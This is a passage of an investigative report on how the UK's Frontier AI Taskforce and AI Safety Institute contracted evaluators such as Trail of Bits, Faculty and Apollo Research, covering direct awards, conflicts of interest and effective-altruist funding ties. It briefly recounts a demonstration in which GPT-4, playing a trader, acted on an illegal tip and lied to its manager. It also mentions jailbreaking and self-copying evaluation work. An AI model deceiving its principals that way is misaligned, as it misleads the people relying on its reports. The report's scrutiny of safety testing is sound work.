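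The Civil Service Commission began a consultation on the rules for departing staff in June 2026 (Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026)). A month later, the Ethics and Integrity Commission urged the Cabinet Office to explore penalties for people who break them (Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026)). At present the Civil Service Commission can publicise a breach, which might embarrass a former permanent secretary but would do little to deter a young engineer with a job offer from an AI lab.

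Stricter leaving rules could also make it harder to recruit, since people are less likely to take a two-year government job if they may have to wait before returning to their careers. In *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*, the Institute for Government, a think tank, links the two issues by presenting reform as part of opening up the civil service.

These proposals mostly concern people leaving government, but the Institute's hardest cases also involve people entering government. After Clifford's resignation, McDonald asked officials to look at strengthening how his department manages conflicts of interest. His department sponsors ARIA, but the Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the review may not cover the Institute's staff.

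## Contracts with safety nonprofits and specialist evaluators

The rules on declarations, share sales and later jobs apply to government appointees. In its first months, the Taskforce had few researchers of its own and relied on outside organisations, including a biosecurity consultancy in Maryland and a nonprofit in Berkeley, to help design and run its tests. Staff at these organisations did not have to fill in civil service declarations.

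The Taskforce named its first six partners on 7 September 2023. Three more joined in October, and Apollo Research and OpenMined brought the total to 11 at the end of that month, according to the Taskforce's second progress report. In February 2024 Hogarth said there were over 20 partners but named only three of the new ones: Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. The government does not seem to have published a full list.

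### The partners and their funding

The safety nonprofits had fairly vague roles. In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that ARC Evals, now METR, would help assess "risks just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley summit, and that Redwood Research would contribute to the same work. Dan Hendrycks and his team at the Center for AI Safety were to connect the Taskforce with other scientists.

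It is unclear whether DSIT paid any of the three nonprofits. There do not seem to be award notices for ARC Evals or Redwood, and departments had to publish contracts worth more than about £12,000, so these two probably worked for nothing or for very little. All three relied on donations, so if they worked unpaid, private donors in effect covered part of the cost of a government programme. That would have saved public money, but DSIT could not have demanded much from them.

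Apollo Research was a new London organisation that studied whether AI models deceive people. The Taskforce worked with it on the loss of human control over AI. At Bletchley, Apollo showed GPT-4 playing a stock trader in a simulation. The model acted on an illegal inside tip and then lied to its manager about it. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023 and another $2,178,700 in a later grant.

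Apollo Research received donations through Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, as a "fiscally sponsored project". Under this common arrangement, an established charity takes in money for a younger organisation that has no charitable status of its own. Apollo told donors on its donations page that Rethink Priorities would pass on all of their money. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026).

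RAND contributed Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team. Mouton was then studying whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. RAND gets most of its income from American government agencies. No contract from 2023 seems to be public. RAND's European arm later won £348,959 of work for the Institute on the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, according to *CNI Monitoring*, a listing on the tender site Stotles.

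The technical firms sold their services, and DSIT certainly paid most of them. Trail of Bits worked on cyberattacks and Gryphon Scientific on biology. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) tested models' cyber abilities and safeguards. Advai, which tests whether AI systems are reliable, grew out of Ministry of Defence contracts, according to *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023). The government announced "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon and the consultancy Faculty in October 2023. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (North East Technology Park, 2023) reproduces the statement. Advai's fee does not seem to be public.

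These firms relied less on donors than the nonprofits did, but some had labs as customers, and the hope of further work gave them a reason to soften criticism of those labs' models. Gryphon had tested Anthropic's models for biological risks, and Pattern Labs later did security testing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Buying without a competition

Until February 2025 the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed these purchases. A ministry buying services worth more than about £139,000, including VAT, normally had to advertise the contract and let suppliers compete. Regulation 32 listed the exceptions. DSIT repeatedly used paragraph (2)(b)(ii), which allowed a direct award if only one supplier could do the work because "competition is absent for technical reasons".

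The exception also applied only if there was no reasonable alternative and DSIT had not created the problem itself by drawing up its requirements too narrowly. DSIT could not, for example, demand experience with one particular model merely because the firm it liked had it.

After a direct award, the ministry had 30 days to publish a notice giving the supplier, the price and the justification. It also had to keep a written record of its reasons, but did not have to publish that record. A rival could challenge the award in court, usually after the winner had started work.

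This test is easy to meet in a new field. The European directive behind the regulations gives the example of know-how that only one supplier has. In 2023, many of the people who had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities had such know-how, because there were few of them and they had developed their own methods. An official who wanted to check whether an alternative existed would probably have had to ask one of them. The first award also made the next one easier to justify, because the firm that had built an evaluation was often the only one that knew how to extend it.

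### The Trail of Bits contract

In the largest early contract, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), DSIT paid Trail of Bits £406,100 to develop evaluations of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The work ran from 18 September to 30 October 2023, ending two days before the summit. The six-week contract cost about as much as three of the Institute's engineers would earn in a year at the top of the 2024 pay scale.

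DSIT justified the direct award by saying that Trail of Bits had "a unique capability", but didn't explain what it was. It was most likely the expertise of Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work. She specialised in checking safety-critical software and, while at OpenAI, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, the company's code-writing model. Very few people had that combination of skills. A competition might still have found another good team among the many cybersecurity firms, but it would have used up most of the time left before the summit.

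The contract was the third in a series. Trail of Bits started work under the first, a four-week contract for £164,700, on 24 July, more than six weeks before the Taskforce named it as a partner. DSIT (2023) published the notice for that contract on the day the work ended. The second contract, for two more weeks in September, cost £88,000, and DSIT (2023) disclosed it only after the work was over. All three notices have the same description, so officials seem to have bought one project a few weeks at a time. The price rose from about £41,000 a week under the first contract to nearly £68,000 under the third. A fourth contract, DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), took the firm's total to £914,400.

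The paperwork for the £406,100 contract is contradictory. DSIT cited Regulation 32 to justify awarding it directly, but also ticked a box saying the purchase fell outside the regulations. On Contracts Finder, a second government register, DSIT (2023) listed the same contract as a "call-off from a framework agreement", meaning a purchase from suppliers who had already competed for a place on an approved list. If that was correct, DSIT did not need to justify a direct award. DSIT also named itself as the body that would review complaints, though later notices list the High Court.

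Carelessness is the simplest explanation. For FutureHouse's contract, DSIT (2024) typed the price, "235084", where the title should be. Some dates are doubtful too. On the main register, DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) gives 9 February 2024 as the day DSIT signed its first contract with Pattern Labs, but on Contracts Finder, DSIT (2024) dated the award to 15 January and the start of work to 1 February. In seven of the notices the signing date is also the publication date, so officials may have entered the day they filled in the form.

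### The other awards

This table lists the known contracts for the Taskforce and the Institute, leaving out Faculty's. Most of the sums exclude VAT.

| Supplier | Work | Sum | Date given | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £164,700 | 24 July 2023 | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £88,000 | 4 September 2023 | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | 18 September 2023 | Direct award (call-off on the second register) |
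| Trail of Bits | Testing safeguards | £255,600 | 1 January 2024 | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | £235,084 | 18 January 2024 | Direct award |
| Gryphon Scientific | Research for the Institute | £267,618 | 23 January 2024 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations and safeguards | £195,434, later £293,151 | 9 February 2024 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | £155,012 | 15 February 2024 | Direct award |
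| Turing Innovations | Attacks on models by human experts | £160,750 | 12 March 2024 | Direct award |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 | 2 July 2024 | Competition, 4 bids |
| Mila | International scientific report | £200,000 | 16 August 2024 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on models and defences | Almost £460,000 | 17 September 2024 | Unclear |
| Smarter Society | Running an evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | 21 October 2024 | Call-off |
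| Frontier Economics | Research over two years | £3,000,000 | 24 December 2024 | Two-stage competition |
| Mila | Next international report | £720,000 | 19 May 2025 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5,000,000 | 1 July 2025 | Competition, 18 bids |
| SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | £63,543 | 2 October 2025 | Direct award |
| RAND Europe | Risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Unclear | Unclear |

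The eight direct awards up to August 2024 came to just under £2 million. DSIT justified nearly all of them with the same sentence, changing only the supplier's name. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) contains the version for Gryphon, and its *Creating suites of tasks ('evals') to use in the evaluation* (2024) contains the one for Rethink Priorities. DSIT did not say in either notice whether a reasonable alternative existed, which was half of the legal test, though it may well have had good answers in its files.

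Smaller contracts were harder to spot. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* concerns a contract with the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. DSIT put the contract on the main register only because a change had raised its value above the threshold.

The awards to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, are the hardest to judge. DSIT paid it £200,000 to work on the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which Bengio was already chairing. Mila was the obvious supplier, but only because the government had picked Bengio. Appointing a respected scientist is hardly the "artificial narrowing" that the regulations forbade, but it shows how an appointment made without a competition can lead to a contract awarded without one.

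By the time of Mila's second contract, the Procurement Act 2023 had replaced the old regulations. A ministry now has to announce most direct awards before it signs them and assess any conflicts of interest. According to the register Find a Tender, DSIT had prepared such an assessment for the £720,000 award and had to wait eight working days after its decision before signing. In a more recent notice, for the National Physical Laboratory, DSIT cited a "lack of reasonable alternatives" as well as technical reasons, so it now claims to have met both parts of the test.

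### From direct awards to larger contracts

The Institute began awarding contracts by competition in 2024, as more organisations learned to test models. In July Deloitte beat three other bidders for a £400,000 contract to build automated chemistry and biology tests, according to DSIT. Deloitte's American firm had bought Gryphon's business that April, so Deloitte may have used some of the same expertise DSIT had bought directly in January. In December the economics consultancy Frontier Economics won £3 million of research work over two years. DSIT wanted a supplier that knew the Institute well and could start new projects quickly (DSIT, 2025).

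In October 2024 the Institute also paid for a fund to "massively increase" its stock of evaluations. DSIT awarded Smarter Society the £2.3 million contract to run the fund, but didn't publish the notice until October 2025, six months after the contract ended (DSIT, 2025). The company handles applications and payments for government and charity grants and has 10 to 20 employees, according to Enterprise League's *Smarter Society*. The £2.3 million probably included the money for evaluators, because it would be a very large fee for five months of administration.

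In the same months, the AI Safety Institute offered a bounty for good tests of whether AI systems can act dangerously on their own. Applicants who passed the first stage received £2,000 for computing costs. The Institute offered £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, and more for an exceptional one. Its own technical staff reviewed the entries. The dates closely match Smarter Society's contract, so the bounty was probably part of the fund, although the Institute did not mention the company.

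The largest contract, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, went to Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025 for £5 million, according to the official notice and tender sites. DSIT had first estimated the value at £2.5 million and did not explain why it doubled. The contract was awarded through a competition, although the notice is on the form for awards without an advertised one. DSIT invited bids through the government's standing list of approved AI suppliers, received 18, and gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20%.

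DSIT describes the work only as "high quality research and evaluations" on AI security risks, though the contract's title adds that it concerns cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. This is an odd fit for Rethink Priorities, whose 2026 fundraising appeal listed its main areas as global health, animal welfare, surveys and "worldview investigations", which include AI and digital minds. But Apollo Research, which did this kind of testing, was still its sponsored project in July 2025. The £5 million was therefore probably for Apollo's work, and perhaps the £155,012 in 2024 was too, but neither notice mentions Apollo.

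If so, the register would show which charity handled the money but not who tested the models. It is also unclear what happened to the contract when Apollo left its sponsor in 2026. DSIT could have avoided the confusion by naming the team in the notice.

### Small suppliers and a shared network

The case for small specialists was strong in 2023. Large consultancies had plenty of staff but little experience of testing frontier models, and the Institute could contract a specialist for six weeks much faster than it could recruit one. It could also supervise them closely. PublicTechnology reports that under the September 2024 contract, the Pattern Labs team met an Institute researcher every week. The Institute also wanted more organisations to be able to do this work. In a tender that appears in Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, it said it aimed to "stimulate the wider safety research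 marketplace".

Open Philanthropy had funded Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo, and some of the Taskforce's own early researchers had worked at the first two. Its funding had helped determine which organisations existed for the Taskforce to choose from, although it didn't choose the Taskforce's partners. Without that money, Apollo might not have existed in October 2023.

People in the field work closely together, as Inspect Evals shows. It is a free collection of more than 90 tests that both the Institute and METR use. Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that maintains it, had done about £110,000 of work for the Institute by September 2025. Arcadia wanted the Institute to pay for three full-time staff but got enough for 1.2, so it asked private donors for $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave $10,000 from money other donors had given him to distribute, and Neel Nanda,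 a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Arcadia had also just hired a technical lead who had spent 20 months at the Institute, and one of its engineers was doing contract work for Anthropic.

None of this is sinister. The sums were small, anyone can inspect the software, and both donors wrote that a larger funder should take over. The greater danger is that staff, suppliers and donors all make the same mistake. In its 2024 bounty, the Institute used self-copying, ARC Evals' speciality, as its example, thanked METR for its guidance and recommended papers by METR and Apollo as models. Self-copying may deserve that attention, but if it doesn't, people who learned the field from the same papers are unlikely to be the first to notice.

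The contract values give a mixed picture of how far one network dominated. Of the nearly £2 million in direct awards up to August 2024, a third went to Trail of Bits and only about 8% to Rethink Priorities, the one supplier with clear roots in effective altruism. The funding of private firms such as Pattern Labs is harder to trace. Across all the contracts in the table, worth about £14.5 million, Rethink Priorities' share was just over a third, and almost all of that share came from the one contract that attracted 18 bids.

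## Faculty AI's contracts

Faculty, a London consultancy that builds AI systems for businesses and governments, received more money without a competition than any other supplier. Unlike METR or Redwood Research, it was funded by fees rather than donations. It started in 2014 with a programme that trained academics as data scientists, and by late 2023 it had over 300 customers, according to a press release from its new partner, the British simulation company Hadean (2023).

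Many of those customers were public bodies. CFOtech UK reported in its coverage of the Taskforce's new partners that Faculty had worked for the government for nearly a decade and had helped build a COVID-19 early warning system and detect ISIS propaganda online. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* puts Faculty's government contracts at £26.6 million or more. Faculty's customers included the NHS and the education and culture ministries.

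Faculty had one notable link to the safety community, its investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a major donor to AI safety work and led Anthropic's first large funding round. He was one of several investors who had together put over £40 million into Faculty, so his investment is weak evidence of how Faculty chose or did its work.

### Four contracts in sixteen months

| Date given | Work | Sum | Procedure |
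|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2023 | AI safety research | £487,325 | Direct award |
| 1 January 2024 | Research on four topics | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
| 21 October 2024 | Survey of attacks and safeguards | £298,630 | Competition, number of bids unclear |
| 20 December 2024 | Redacted | Redacted | Order under an agreement for approved suppliers |

DSIT signed the first contract two days before the Taskforce named its first six partners, but Faculty was not among them. The government didn't announce Faculty as a partner until October (IT Security Guru, *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, 2023). DSIT had published the award notice on 4 October, a day before the legal deadline (DSIT, *AI Safety Research Services*, 2023).

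The contract was worth more than any single award to Trail of Bits. DSIT described it in one line: "AI Safety Research Services - Link to a unique capability Faculty have." It justified the direct award by saying that only Faculty could supply the services, for technical reasons, but didn't identify the capability or say how long the work would last. Price was the only criterion for judging tenders, though DSIT received just one.

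According to CFOtech UK, Faculty's task was to find out how much large language models could help a novice with bad intentions, and how future systems might increase that risk. Gryphon, RAND and Trail of Bits were already working on parts of the same question. Faculty may still have offered something they lacked, such as its experience with terrorist propaganda, but outsiders can't tell from the notice.

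The second contract was more than twice as large and ran for only three months, from 11 January to 11 April 2024. DSIT (2024) listed four subjects:

- "Multi modal models", which handle images or sound as well as text.
- A "jailbreaking pipeline", presumably a system for producing and trying out many attacks on a model's safeguards.
- "Spear-phishing", or fraudulent messages written for one particular victim.
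- "Bio data obfuscation", which DSIT didn't explain. It might mean keeping dangerous biological data from a model, or disguising a harmful request so that the safeguards miss it.

This work cost about £81,000 a week. The total would have paid nearly eight of the Institute's engineers for a year at the top of the 2024 pay scale, when the Institute had only 23 technical researchers. DSIT gave no reason in the notice for choosing Faculty. It dated the award to New Year's Day and classified the research as "works", the procurement term for construction, so the notice's small details are no more reliable than those in DSIT's other notices.

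These two contracts and the Institute's eight direct awards to other suppliers up to August 2024 were worth about £3.5 million in total. Faculty received 44% of that, and Rethink Priorities, which has its roots in effective altruism, received about 4%. There is a good case that DSIT was too ready to skip competitions, but the main beneficiary was an established government contractor.

### The safeguards survey and the redacted order

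By autumn 2024 DSIT had invited other approved suppliers to bid against Faculty, though they may not have done so. The Institute wanted a partner to study selected "closed-source" systems, whose inner workings the companies keep private. In *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), DSIT asked for a map of each system's weak points, the ways an attacker might use them, and the defences in place. The Institute would use this to build threat models of how criminals might get past a system's safeguards and misuse it.

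The contract's winner would be a "significant strategic collaborator" of the Institute's safeguards team and supply "key information" for its work. If Faculty overlooked a weakness, the Institute might overlook it too. The notice doesn't name the systems.

The work ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. The AI Safety Institute's order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), also lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. A second notice from DSIT gives the same price and cites the same order form, so it almost certainly describes the same contract.

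DSIT blacked out the subject, price and dates of the fourth contract before publishing it. The unredacted parts of DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* order form of 20 December (2024) show an initial three-month term, an option for three more months, and weekly meetings between the two parties. Faculty would pay for computing up to a fixed limit and the government would pay the rest. This suggests that the work involved experiments on AI models rather than a written survey.

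Some of the redactions are hard to defend. DSIT had a plausible commercial reason to hide the price. But it used the exemption for personal data to hide the contract's start and end dates and Faculty's company registration number, which DSIT had already published in a notice that January.

The three contracts with known prices total £1.84 million. Published research that credits Faculty with the results is hard to find. Some of the findings may have gone into the Institute's reports without naming Faculty, and it would be unwise to publish a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. But outsiders can't tell from the public documents whether the government got good value.

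### The drone report

In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. Much of the evidence had been public since November 2023, when Hadean said in a press release that the partnership would draw on Faculty's experience of "developing and deploying AI models onto UAVs" (unmanned aircraft). The two companies planned to work on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "exploring autonomous swarming", in which a group of drones coordinates its own movements.

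Hadean didn't mention weapons, and the same software could support surveillance or a rescue. Faculty told the *Guardian* that it helped its defence partners build safer and more robust systems, and that it followed its own ethics policies and Ministry of Defence guidelines. It would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. DSIT refused to discuss individual contracts.

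The *Guardian*'s owner had backed GMG Ventures, a venture fund that had invested in Faculty.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol who studies public procurement, asked in the article how a company with such a broad AI business kept its advice to the Institute independent, and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there in its other work. He didn't accuse Faculty of wrongdoing.

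### When the conflict belongs to a company

Sanchez-Graells was describing an organisational conflict of interest. A company has one when its other business could bias its work for a client, or when that work gives it an unfair advantage elsewhere. The conflict can exist even if no employee has a personal interest, such as owning shares or wanting a new job. An engineer could test a model honestly while her employer decided which findings to stress, or which of her colleagues should see them.

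Suppose a consultancy earns £300,000 from the Institute for testing a lab's safeguards for weaknesses, and £3 million a year from helping companies install that lab's models. A harsh report could damage the larger business. The consultancy might also learn of a weakness before anyone else and sell its customers a fix. If it helped the Institute decide what counts as a good safeguard, it could later charge labs for advice on meeting that standard.

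Faculty's drone work doesn't fit this pattern well. Software that recognises objects from the air is very different from a general-purpose chatbot, and a defence contract gives Faculty no obvious reason to evaluate a chatbot leniently. The worry about reusing knowledge is stronger, because military and intelligence customers could use what a company knows about jailbreaking models or writing convincing phishing messages. But those customers belong to the same government as the Institute, and that government might be happy for them to have this knowledge.

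Faculty's relationship with OpenAI deserved more attention. Hadean described Faculty as OpenAI's "first implementation partner", meaning that it helped organisations use OpenAI's technology. Faculty's work for the Institute included studying the safeguards of closed-source systems, the best known of which were OpenAI's. If it surveyed an OpenAI product, it had a commercial interest in finding few faults, because its own customers were buying that product with its help. It also sold AI safety services, which gave it an opposite interest in making the risks look serious. Neither interest shows that its findings were wrong.

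### What the contracts require

The two order forms from late 2024 adopt version 1.0.2 of the standard terms of the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), then the government's central purchasing body. Two related sets of CCS terms are probably very close to that version. The CCS's *Core Terms* (2020), from a similar purchasing agreement, requires the supplier to ensure that neither it nor its staff have an actual or potential conflict of interest, and to promptly report any that arises or seems likely. The buyer can then end the contract immediately or take any other steps it thinks necessary, which could include keeping the supplier away from one lab's models.

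Suppliers also can't "use or exploit" the buyer's confidential information for any other purpose without written consent. Under CCS's *Core Terms* (2021), the next version of the terms that Faculty signed up to, the buyer can terminate the contract immediately if the supplier breaks the rules on conflicts or confidentiality, or acts in a way that would "diminish the public trust" in the buyer.

These rules address much of what Sanchez-Graells asked, but they depend on the supplier recognising and reporting its own conflicts. Faculty might honestly have concluded that it had none, depending on how a conflict is defined. The Food Standards Agency's own standard terms define one by reference to the "financial or personal duties" of the supplier or its staff, and a commercial partnership with a lab may or may not create such a duty. The Institute added no special terms to the safeguards contract,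 such as a ban on working for the labs whose systems Faculty was studying. It's unclear whether Faculty declared its OpenAI or defence work, or how officials responded if it did.

Under the 2021 terms, the buyer owns any new intellectual property, such as software or test designs, and the supplier may use it only to carry out the contract. DSIT added a special term to the December 2024 contract that kept the Institute's ownership but gave Faculty a permanent licence to reuse the work. Faculty must tell the Institute before reusing it, and the Institute can refuse if it has a reasonable justification.

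DSIT agreed that Faculty could generally use its work for the Institute elsewhere, less than three weeks before the *Guardian* asked whether it could. This may have been sensible, since a supplier that can reuse its tools may charge less, and wider use of good safety tests is one of the Institute's aims. The right to refuse also gives officials a chance to stop a harmful use if they know enough about Faculty's other customers to spot one, though no contract can remove the knowledge that engineers gained from the work.

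The full contracts for the two direct awards don't seem to be public, so it's unclear whether similar conditions applied to the other £1.5 million of work. The notice for Faculty's first contract has no entry for the conflicts assessment that the newer procurement rules require.

### Hogarth's former shares

Ian Hogarth sold his own Faculty shares, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology doesn't give the date. He may still have owned them when the department signed Faculty's first contract, 12 weeks after he became chair.

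If he did, his agreement with DSIT should have kept him from profiting from the contract or taking part in the decision to award it. No public document shows whether he stood aside or took part. The timing is a fair reason to ask for the sale date, but it is far from enough to show that he helped Faculty get the work.

Officials had judged Faculty to be outside the Taskforce's scope and left it off the list, but within three months it was one of the Taskforce's largest suppliers. The officials seem to have thought more about which companies the Taskforce might test than which ones it might pay. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the advisory board, still held Faculty shares in January 2025, so he probably owned them when DSIT placed the redacted order in December.

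### Faculty under Accenture

Faculty now belongs to Accenture, a consulting company with about 784,000 staff. The two companies announced the deal on 6 January 2026 without disclosing the price (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026). BusinessCloud (2026) put the price at more than $1 billion. The sale closed on 16 March, when Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026).

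Accenture's ownership of Faculty makes an organisational conflict of interest more likely. Accenture helps large companies adopt AI and has partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a harsh finding about almost any leading model could affect part of its business. The 2021 terms let a government buyer end a contract if the supplier changes ownership without the buyer's written approval, but the Institute could have used this only if it still had a contract with Faculty in March 2026.

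It's unclear whether Faculty still works for the Institute. The safeguards work was due to finish in March 2025, and the redacted order probably ended by that summer unless DSIT extended it beyond the published terms. Faculty's later public contracts are for other parts of government. In August 2025 it won £1.5 million of work on trial AI systems to support the government's "reset" of relations with the EU, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The Home Office (2025) then hired it to help build AI infrastructure until August 2027. No current contract with the Institute seems to be public, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because DSIT took a year to publish its award to Smarter Society.

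## The Citizens' investigation and the charge of effective-altruist influence

In the second half of October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens published a report on four people connected with the Taskforce: Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford. The group said AI was already doing harm, and blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the government's interest in a far-off apocalypse. Byline Times carried a version of the findings. DSIT did not respond to a request for comment or to a question about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

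Most of the facts in the investigation are right. But The Citizens mostly documented ties, and left readers to work out whether these ties gave anyone a stake in the Taskforce's decisions or changed any of those decisions.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the advisory board while the Taskforce was arranging access to OpenAI's models. The Citizens reported that in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) had itself disclosed both relationships when it announced the grant, and wrote that it had discussed the proposal with its technical advisers.

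Open Philanthropy had an obvious conflict of interest in 2017, because one of its advisers worked for the organisation it was about to fund. That conflict did not give Christiano a stake in a British testing programme six years later.

The same disclosure includes a more relevant tie, which The Citizens left out. Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the house, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, was one of the Taskforce's first partners.

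Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had therefore founded an organisation that the Taskforce was working with. That gave him a real interest in the partnership even if no money changed hands, because working with a government gives a young nonprofit prestige and contacts. But nobody has shown that Christiano recommended ARC Evals, and officials would probably have approached it anyway because so few groups had its experience.

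Any OpenAI shares that Christiano had kept would have been a more serious problem, much like Hogarth's shares in Anthropic. The Citizens wrote that it was unclear whether Christiano had any, and it still is, though DSIT could easily have clarified this.

Byline Times added that Christiano was a director of Ought, a nonprofit that took $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. FTX collapsed before the Taskforce existed and had nothing to gain from it, so the connection was at most an embarrassment.

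Christiano has since returned to OpenAI in a different role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that the company announced his appointment on 9 September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He remains a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, but will take no part there in anything to do with OpenAI or in any model evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions criticism that AI companies are hiring officials to influence regulation.

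Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board in 2026 is the kind of move The Citizens worried about, but it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023. He has also said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026)).

### David Krueger's $2.3 million

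Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies". That figure roughly matches the five grants The Citizens listed, which add up to $2.34 million, but the word "personally" is misleading.

Most of the money went to Krueger's research group at Cambridge, according to the funders' own records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million for the group from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who also invested in Faculty. The Citizens gave a figure of $880,000, probably because $120,000 was due to another funder. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), that fund gave Krueger's new laboratory $200,000 on the understanding that it would get back the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him. The laboratory therefore ended up with $1.08 million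 from the two funds, as The Citizens calculated.

The largest grant is harder to trace. It probably came from a $14.5 million round of alignment research grants in April 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*). Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, names Krueger among the recipients in its notice of the round, but the notice doesn't seem to give his share.

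| Funder | Sum | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Probably the University of Cambridge | Probably research on truthful and honest AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | Cambridge in America, a charity | General support for the research group |
| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 over four years | Cambridge in America, for the university | Machine-learning research |
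| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | Krueger's laboratory | Computing and researchers' salaries |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 | Unclear | Unclear |

The Citizens also missed a $140,050 grant from Open Philanthropy to another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to support its work with Krueger. That grant brings the total to nearly $2.5 million.

Unlike a salary, a research grant pays for students and computers, and a professor can't spend it on personal expenses. But professors still benefit from grants, because more money means a larger group, more papers and a better chance of promotion. Someone whose students depend on a few like-minded funders also has a reason not to offend them. The Long-Term Future Fund noted that its money was unrestricted, so Krueger had a lot of freedom in how he spent it. He should have declared these grants to DSIT, and may well have done so.

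It is much less clear that the grants gave him a stake in the Taskforce's decisions. His funders wanted people to take catastrophic risk seriously, so they would have been pleased if he had steered the research programme that way. But Krueger says he was already worried in 2012, years before these grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund chose him partly for his record of work on AI safety. His beliefs probably attracted the money, which then helped him build a safety laboratory at Cambridge and made him a more obvious recruit for a ministry.

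Krueger had a chance to influence the Taskforce because he helped plan its research before the summit, but he was unhappy with the result. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he quit mainly because he could not continue his public campaigning and because the work did not seem adequate to the risk. He thinks safety testing is immature and gives "false assurances". If his funders had hoped to steer the unit through him, it still did not become the unit he wanted.

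The Citizens asked why ministers had not picked experts with a different outlook. One answer is that few others had the skills. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report partly supports this. It names only one university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with enough people working on technical AI safety. It also acknowledges that effective altruism had influenced "a large fraction" of people in the field, and treats this as a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside the movement. An official looking for people to test models for dangerous abilities would therefore have come across effective altruists without looking for them. The shortage of skills is a good defence of the research appointments, but a poor one of the advisory board, because its members did not have to run tests.

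The Citizens did not mention another tie in the fund's report, a $41,869 grant to an anonymous Oxford student whose supervisor was Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director. In a field this small, a determined reporter could connect almost anyone to effective-altruist money in two steps, so a connection on its own proves little.

### Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford

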